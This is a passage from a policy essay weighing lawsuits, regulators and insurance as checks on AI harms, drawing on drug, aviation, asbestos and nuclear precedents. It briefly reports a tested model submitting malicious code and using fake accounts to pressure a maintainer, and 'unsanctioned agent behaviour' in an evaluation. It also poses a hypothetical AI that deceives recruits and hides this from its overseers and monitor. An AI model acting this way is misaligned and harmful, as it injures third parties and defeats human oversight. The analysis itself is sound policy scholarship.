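In the hospital case, the daughter's expert would have to reconstruct the agent's behavior long after the break-in. A regulator could run much the same tests before anyone used the agent. It can also hire its own specialists instead of choosing between the two sides' experts, and it doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. But regulators may lack staff, depend on the companies they oversee or take orders from politicians. A fair comparison has to judge both courts and regulators on accuracy, speed, expertise and independence.

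### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Thalidomide was already on sale in dozens of other countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She had 60 days by law to review it. Whenever she told the company that its application was incomplete, it had to send more data and the 60 days began again.

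Kelsey kept refusing to approve thalidomide despite constant pressure from Richardson-Merrell, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that in May 1961 she complained to the company that it apparently knew of evidence of nerve damage and had not openly disclosed it. Late that year, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

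For most of this time, Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but she didn't need any because the company had to show that the drug was safe. In a lawsuit, the families would have had to prove that it was dangerous. Some American babies were still affected, because doctors had handed out samples and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 births.

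Richardson-Merrell also made Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug that lawsuits later drove off the American market. The FDA was right to approve Bendectin and to keep thalidomide out, while several juries were wrong about Bendectin. But the agency left Vioxx on sale for years. In a 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, three were later withdrawn over safety, and 71, including those three, needed a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety alert. That is a good record, although the researchers could not count useful drugs that the agency had refused or delayed.

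### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

American law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf, because the agency could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made the plane's MCAS flight-control software more powerful, letting it move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA never fully assessed the stronger version itself. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of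 its pilots had deceived the agency about the change. Their deception kept MCAS out of the manuals that airline pilots used.

The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency gave pilots new instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

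The MAX was a terrible failure in a generally excellent record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Still, AI regulators could easily repeat the FAA's mistake. An agency that lacks specialists will be tempted to let developers check their own work. When America's car safety regulator had to judge Toyota's software, it at least asked NASA for help.

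### How long does a rule take?

The best official figures on regulatory delay come from workplace safety. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

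At OSHA's average pace, an agency that began work on an AI rule when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would finish in December 2030, more than seven years later. That is longer than the six years between crash and verdict in the Toyota and Tesla cases. However, a safety standard protects workers at every covered company, while a verdict decides one dispute.

Delay is partly a choice. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of the standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The deadlines may not fully explain the faster pace, because Congress also exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but it had not done so since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence hard to gather. When it tried again in 2021, with a rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested,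 the Supreme Court blocked the rule within about two months.

Kelsey could act within 60 days because she was deciding on one product rather than writing a rule for a whole industry. Thalidomide also stayed off the market while she waited for better evidence, so the delay cost the company sales but did not expose the public to the drug. When an agency regulates a workplace hazard, workers keep breathing hazardous dust until it finishes its rule. An AI regulator would therefore act much faster by approving individual models than by writing a detailed new rule for each danger.

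### Judges review the regulators

Experts and officials told GAO that strict court review was one reason OSHA took so long to issue rules. Companies can challenge a new rule in court, so an agency has to prepare its evidence for judges as well as for scientists.

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, which it issued in July 1989. The ban would have phased out almost all uses by 1997. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld Clarence Borel's verdict in 1973, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give enough protection, and they held that the agency had not properly considered milder measures or the dangers of substitutes.

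The judges also objected to the cost. They calculated that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, or $30 million to $40 million per life. They noted that more people would probably die from swallowing toothpicks. Their objection was reasonable for pipes and shingles. They acknowledged that the case for banning asbestos brakes was stronger, but they threw out that ban too.

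The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that law for the next quarter of a century. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to decide whether a chemical is too risky without considering cost. The EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, more than three decades after the ruling that had contributed to the delay. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to stop using chrysotile.

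In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave judges more power over agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since *Chevron* in 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view, particularly if it is well reasoned.

After the ruling, judges still defer to an agency's findings of fact if the agency had enough evidence and explained its reasoning. Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. Older decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

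Suppose Congress required a license for any AI model that "substantially assists" cyberattacks. Whether a model helped novices break into a test network would be a question of fact, and judges should usually defer to the regulator on it. What counts as "substantial" would be a question of law, which judges would decide themselves unless Congress had told the regulator to define the term. The distinction can be hard to draw. In her dissent, Justice Kagan gave the example of a statute covering any "protein", which would leave judges to decide when a chain of amino acids is long or complex enough to count.

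*Loper Bright* is therefore a good reason to write AI statutes carefully, but not to give up on regulation. Having no statute is a bigger problem. Just Security, a legal website, argues that if the federal government required licenses for AI models without a plausible basis in legislation, courts would immediately stop it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, adds that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to federal rules for models whose weights anyone can download.

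### What can governments test?

Regulators can now examine AI models in ways that few plaintiffs could afford. The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and within about two years its researchers had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given it models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

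On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from its hardest cybersecurity test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April.

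Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded only three-quarters of the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the model could do if its safeguards failed than of what an ordinary user could do with it, and a regulator needs to know both. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company, the institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on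 the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

This is far better evidence than a jury is likely to get. The testers had the right version of the model, ran it repeatedly and could control its safeguards. In a lawsuit, an expert might wait years for access to a model that the company had already retired.

However, testing only helps prevent harm if somebody can act on the results. The AI Security Institute advises governments and cannot block a release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, 2026. The institute published its findings three months later. Testing also carries risks. The institute disclosed that "unsanctioned agent behaviour" occurred during a routine cyber evaluation, and it has recently changed how it secures its tests.

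### The American government stops a release

The American government had promised a voluntary system. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the order covered, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

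Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use. Researchers at Amazon then reported getting around Fable's safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied.

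The two sides disagree about why this happened. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had simply asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without any trick.

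Fortune (2026) reported that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Anthropic had trained new filters to block the reported technique 99.9% of the time, and that CAISI had tested them. The filters would also block harmless coding requests more often.

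The government stopped Fable three days after its release and had a fix within three weeks, which is much faster than courts or ordinary rule-making. It is much less clear that the government was right about the danger. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, so Fable may have added little risk. Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

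OpenAI soon received similar treatment. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on June 26, and the government approved a general release in July. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He writes that a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly regard the government's requests as voluntary.

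The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in August but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If it does, the British institute could lose access to American models before release. The framework also leaves out openly released models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

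Conner is right that this system works like licensing, but it lacks the features that make licensing trustworthy, such as public criteria, written reasons and a clear route to court.

### The European Union's timetable

The European Union chose public rules, and it has struggled to apply them on time. Its AI Act became law in August 2024. The Act's obligations take effect in stages, and EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to change the last two dates.

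| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
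| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys, originally due in August 2027 |

Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

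The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the main high-risk rules will arrive more than six and a half years later. That is not much faster than OSHA. The proposal predated ChatGPT, so legislators had to add the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those duties matter most for advanced AI, and they are already in force.

### Are regulators captured, outpaced or politically directed?

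Critics say regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. The 737 MAX supports this objection, although the FAA's main problem was that it depended on Boeing for information, and Boeing abused that dependence. Kelsey's refusal shows that a single reviewer can resist heavy pressure when the law puts the burden of proof on the company. For AI, the best protection is probably a public body with enough skilled staff to run its own tests. The British institute shows that a government can build one. But its early access to models depends largely on developers' cooperation, so a regulator should have a legal right to test them.

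There is more evidence for the objection that regulators cannot keep up. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". The institute had already underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security) reports that newer models have exceeded those projections too.

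At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks would become about 900,000 times longer during the 93 months OSHA takes on average to set a standard. Nobody should expect the trend to last that long, but the comparison shows why a statute should not list particular tests or abilities. Congress could require developers to pass tests that an agency updates as models improve, and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate that decision expressly. Courts are no better able to keep up. The institute recognized its mistake about Zero Energy within months, and in that time a trial court might not even have decided which experts to hear.

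The June episode makes political direction the most worrying of the three objections in the United States. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when the Commerce Department acted. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". But Amazon had reported a real way around the safeguards, and the government lifted its order within weeks and also restricted OpenAI's next model. The public evidence does not show that politics decided the matter, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the government has published neither its standards nor its findings.

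Federal judges hold office for life and have to explain their rulings, so they are better protected from this kind of pressure. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This model is better than the June order or the asbestos ban because a regulator could stop a dangerous release at once, and a judge could check its reasons within weeks, before a mistaken order did lasting damage to the developer.

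## Can courts deal with harms that cannot be undone or paid for?

No court can bring back the victims of a pandemic, though a judge can lift a mistaken order against an AI developer. Courts normally respond to harm by awarding money, and the threat of having to pay is supposed to make companies careful. For the worst harms that AI could do, this approach can fail even if the judge and jury understand the evidence perfectly.

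An AI system may cause losses greater than everything its developer owns. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The victims' families could sue, but they would recover very little because the developer would go bankrupt.

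A worse catastrophe could leave no working courts, either because humans were extinct or because society was too disrupted for the legal system to function. If a developer expects that no one could sue it after such a disaster, the threat of liability gives it no reason to prevent one, even if it has enough money to pay large damages.

Dangerous conduct that injures nobody gives no one a claim for damages. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, and reported in October that no harm had resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

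The maintainer would almost certainly lose a negligence suit, because negligence requires an injury. Any working time he wasted would be a purely financial loss, which negligence law rarely covers. Yet the incident revealed more about the danger of such models than many accidents that injure people do.

### Making developers pay for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster they could not pay for when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

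A system that behaves like this might have done far more damage in another job. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would add this sum as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay for the risk while it still had money and a court could still collect it.

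Under current law, courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in an AI case. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if the damages are meant to deter, and that state courts or legislatures could drop it.

They could not drop the constitutional limits. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of 145 times the ordinary damages and said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. An award of nine times would give the participants $90 million to share, less than 5% of the expected harm.

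Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples. The most useful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award against an energy company that had caused $19,000 of damage. The justices considered how much the victim would have lost if the company's scheme had succeeded, which resembles Weil's reasoning about near misses.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's trillion dollars of harm would fall on people outside the drug trial. This is a more serious obstacle than the ratio, and a state legislature could not remove it by rewriting tort law. The legislature could instead create a penalty payable to the state, but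 the penalty would have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

### Where would the jury get its probability?

Weil admits that estimating the chance of a catastrophe that never happened is very difficult, but says regulators face the same difficulty, since they need some idea of the risk to decide how strict to be. A jury also has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. On AXRP, he explains that jurors would hear experts from both sides and decide how much risk the developer should have seen in this system at release, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

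He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. The argument holds only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose half of all juries put the risk in the drug case at 0.02% and half put it at 0.38%. The average estimate is still 0.2%, but the awards are $200 million and $3.8 billion. A developer with $2 billion could not pay the larger award in full, so its expected loss would be $1.1 billion rather than $2 billion. A constitutional limit that cuts only the largest awards also lowers the expected loss.

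The estimate matters even more when the risk is extinction. Weil mentions a system that carries a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk, or one in a million, of human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, the jury would add $1 billion for the first and $80 billion for the second. If the true chance of extinction were one in a billion, the second figure would fall to $80 million. No expert can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance.

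A judge could reasonably exclude the expert's estimate. Under Rule 702, the plaintiff must show that the estimate comes from a reliable method, but nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against a record of past ones, and its error rate is unknown. Weil has urged safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating these risks. Until they do, a regulator has an advantage that Weil overlooks, because it can require a precaution without first proving a precise probability to a court.

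### What if no smaller accident comes first?

The $2 billion award deters a developer fully only if the smaller accident is certain to happen and the victims are certain to win. If there is a 10% chance of both, the developer expects to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, or 2,000 times the ordinary damages. If the chance is 1%, the jury would have to award $200 billion. Few developers could pay that, and inability to pay is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

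Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely, and that developers might find a cheap way to prevent the small accident without making the large one less likely. In the drug case, a nurse could telephone each volunteer to check that he had agreed freely. This would protect the volunteers, but the system would be just as likely to deceive people in its next job. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

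Events in 2026 partly support him. The attack on Hugging Face and the British test were both warnings that fell short of catastrophe. But such warnings may be common and still rarely lead to lawsuits. Hugging Face has not sued, and the software maintainer had no injury to sue over, so neither incident has produced a damages award that a jury could add to.

### Why a firm facing ruin may take more risk

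If a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt a developer, strict liability gives it no financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion one. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer may even profit from the greater danger. In his example, a developer can release its model in a way that carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, or in a way that carries a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster but earns considerably more if nothing goes wrong. The second release adds $40 billion of expected harm without increasing what the developer can lose, so the developer would choose it for the extra profit.

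Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because of how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that better testing might save the firm from ruin. She cannot make that argument under strict liability, and decisions may pass to people who worry less about risk. This is persuasive as long as the company expects a jury to consider its precautions fairly, but a jury might be reluctant to clear anyone after a trillion-dollar disaster.

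A firm is more tempted to gamble if it is already insolvent. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $10 billion over an earlier model. A cautious release of its next model would earn $1 billion, which would still leave the owners with nothing. A reckless release has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion, which would leave them with $15 billion after the debt is paid. Otherwise it earns nothing and harms strangers. Very large punitive awards could put more developers in this position, which is a good reason to require money for victims before a model's release rather than after an accident.

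### When does insurance make anyone safer?

Under Weil's insurance requirement, a developer would start paying for the risk at release, through its premiums, instead of waiting for a verdict. Weil would let developers insure themselves instead if investors put up enough money.

Insurance can't cover the largest losses, though. On AXRP, Weil puts the limit of existing policies at about $10 billion. Trout estimates that a company can get at most $20 billion by combining several policies, which is 2% of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds, so one such disaster could use up nearly all of it.

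The main benefit would have to come from insurers preventing accidents, and their record is mixed. Insurance can make a company careless, because the insurer pays for accidents. Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when a policy is large and the client is a big company they can afford to inspect. For example, studies suggest that insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks makes companies safer, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes them less safe. Car insurers tested how well vehicles protect people in a crash long before the federal safety regulator did.

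When accidents are small and frequent, insurers may do little more than set premiums and adjust them as claims come in. Even crude premiums do some good if they rise with deployment, because they give a developer a reason to deploy less. But they give it no reason to choose a safer design if the insurer cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones.

Trout warns against requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of general cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each for named catastrophes, and bar them from using such subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the insured amount, but that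 the market would fail well before cover reached $2 billion. The government would then have to push developers to form a jointly owned insurer, or make existing insurers share the risk.

This is a better plan than a broad requirement, because one specialized insurer would have money at stake and the staff to inspect a handful of companies. Trout disagrees with Ramakrishnan and prefers strict liability, partly because under negligence an insurer can save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. If courts compare each developer with its rivals, a single insurer for all of them has little reason to raise the standard they must meet. Ramakrishnan's argument matters more for losses above the insured amount, where neither the insurer nor the developer has anything more to lose.

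### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when utilities would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe, and it set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a 5% surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

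The scheme paid victims quickly in its one large test, the 1979 partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

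A larger accident could exceed the limit. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Even that money could arrive slowly, because the law caps each owner's contribution at $24.7 million a year per reactor.

Insurers helped to make nuclear plants safer. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the only company selling the liability insurance that plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But sharing the cost of accidents was not enough to make plant owners police one another, and they formed an effective industry safety body only after the Three Mile Island accident.

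Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the nuclear scheme as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects it because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can enforce the necessary rules, whereas nobody knows how to do this for the most powerful AI. He wants developers to bear as much of the risk as they can. He is right about the cap, because Alphabet could pay far more than $16 billion, and a cap at that level would remove its reason to prevent any loss between the cap and its total assets.

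The shared payments are more worth copying, because they provide more money than one struggling company has. But the nuclear industry spreads the cost over 95 reactors, while five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion.

### Insurers retreat from AI

In 2025 most ordinary accidents involving AI were probably insured, because standard business policies did not mention AI. Insurers have since begun to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. Insurers have good reason to be cautious. As Lyons points out, one mistake by an AI system that inspects products on a factory line can let thousands of identical defects through, and the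 claims all arrive together.

Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that one lawyer sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and that insurers operating under state approval offered no replacement cover. By contrast, some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

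Ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Congress filled that gap with compulsory cover. It has done nothing similar for AI. If the security firm in the hospital case had a policy with the broadest exclusion, the company most at fault might have neither insurance nor money to pay the patient's daughter. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help build an AI insurance market, mainly because businesses will adopt AI faster if they can insure it. This aim differs from Weil's and could lead to cheap cover that does little for safety.

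In October 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance also did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement with copyright owners. That settlement was less than a tenth of Trout's $20 billion ceiling, so a developer's actual cover may run out long before that ceiling is reached.

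### Can a judge stop the danger first?

An injunction avoids the problem of unpayable damages by preventing the harm. To get one before trial in a federal court, a plaintiff must show that she will probably win her case and that she will likely suffer harm that money cannot repair. She must also show that the balance of hardships favors her and that the order would serve the public interest. In a 2008 case about whales and Navy sonar, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring the case, which requires an actual or imminent injury to her.

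A catastrophe is irreparable, but it is seldom likely. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and a sensible regulator would stop it. A judge who applied the test literally would refuse to, because there is a 99% chance that no one would die. Some federal courts accept a weaker legal case when the balance of hardships strongly favors the plaintiff, but they still require the harm to be likely.

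The suits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, show how courts treat such fears. In March 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the environmental law they relied on did not apply because the American government's share of the project was too small. In 2010 an appeals court held that the remaining plaintiff lacked standing because his fear of future harm was speculative. It added that the American government did not control the collider.

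Opponents also failed in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008. Two years later, Germany's Constitutional Court said that a claimant had to explain how the experiments could conceivably cause the alleged harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

The collider has since run for years without disaster. Physicists had good reason to expect this, because cosmic rays constantly cause more energetic collisions in the atmosphere. But the American courts dismissed the case on grounds unrelated to that evidence, and would have done so even if the physicists had been wrong.

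Opponents of a much smaller experiment won in court in the 1980s. The National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, had approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to protect them from frost. Activists led by Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 Judge John Sirica halted the release. An appeals court upheld that part of his order the next year because the agency had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread.

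Rifkin had to show only that a federal agency had skipped an assessment the law required, not that the bacteria were dangerous. His suit helped delay the field tests by about three years. Scientists carried them out in 1987, with no known harm. A similar suit over AI would need a similar legal duty, but a private company can release a model without any federal approval that opponents could challenge in this way.

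Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. She alleged that the company's automated system had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" the previous August and shut it down, and that an employee had restored it the next day. Police had since arrested him over bomb threats and an assault, and he had recently left a mental health facility. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued.

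Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government. He also told it to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. She could point to a particular person's threats against her, and the order placed almost no burden on OpenAI because it had already suspended him.

The maintainer in the British test would find it much harder to get an order. He could show that a model had attacked his project once, but he would also need evidence that it was likely to happen to him again. In 1983 the US Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. The AI Security Institute has changed how it secures its tests since the attack on the maintainer's project, which makes a repeat less likely.

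The advocacy groups that asked a California court in November to halt development by five leading AI companies have avoided some of these obstacles, because state courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing. Under California's unfair competition law, a group can sue if it has lost money or property, which can include staff time spent responding to the conduct it is suing over. But Kahn only had to weigh one woman's safety against a single account that OpenAI had already blocked. Halting five companies' work would impose enormous costs on them and their customers, so a judge would need much stronger evidence that a catastrophe was close.

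## How can lawsuits and regulation be made to work together?

Judges could more easily tell a careful developer from a careless one if a legislature had already set safety rules for developers. But the legislature would also have to decide how those rules affect lawsuits.

### What should following the rules count for?

Suppose a law requires developers to test models for hacking ability before release. A developer runs the tests and releases its model, which then disables a hospital. The developer's compliance could defeat an injured patient's claim, help the developer persuade a jury, or make no difference.

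American law contains all three approaches. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device bars most state claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a jury find a drug's warning inadequate even though the FDA had approved the label. Under strict liability, complying with regulations does not affect whether a company is liable.

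In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a policy writer who briefly advised the Trump White House on AI, argues for deferring to regulators. He objects to juries finding Roundup dangerous when the EPA did not. If the EPA had called it carcinogenic and a jury had declared it safe, he writes, everyone would think that absurd. A reader of the newsletter replied that regulators make mistakes too.

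If regulatory approval is a complete defense to lawsuits, people may be unable to sue over harms the regulator failed to prevent. From 1996 until 2024, Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs, so patients there generally could not sue Merck over Vioxx, which the FDA had left on sale for years. A complete defense also removes a company's legal reason to act on dangers that only it knows about.

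Van der Merwe and colleagues favor caution about defenses based on regulatory compliance. Under the default rule, compliance helps a defendant but does not decide the case. This is the best starting point for AI, because the rules are new and developers know more than officials. The defense should get stronger as the official review gets more thorough. Courts should defer much more to a regulator that has tested a particular model for a particular danger than to one that has only received a form.

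### When does breaking a rule prove carelessness?

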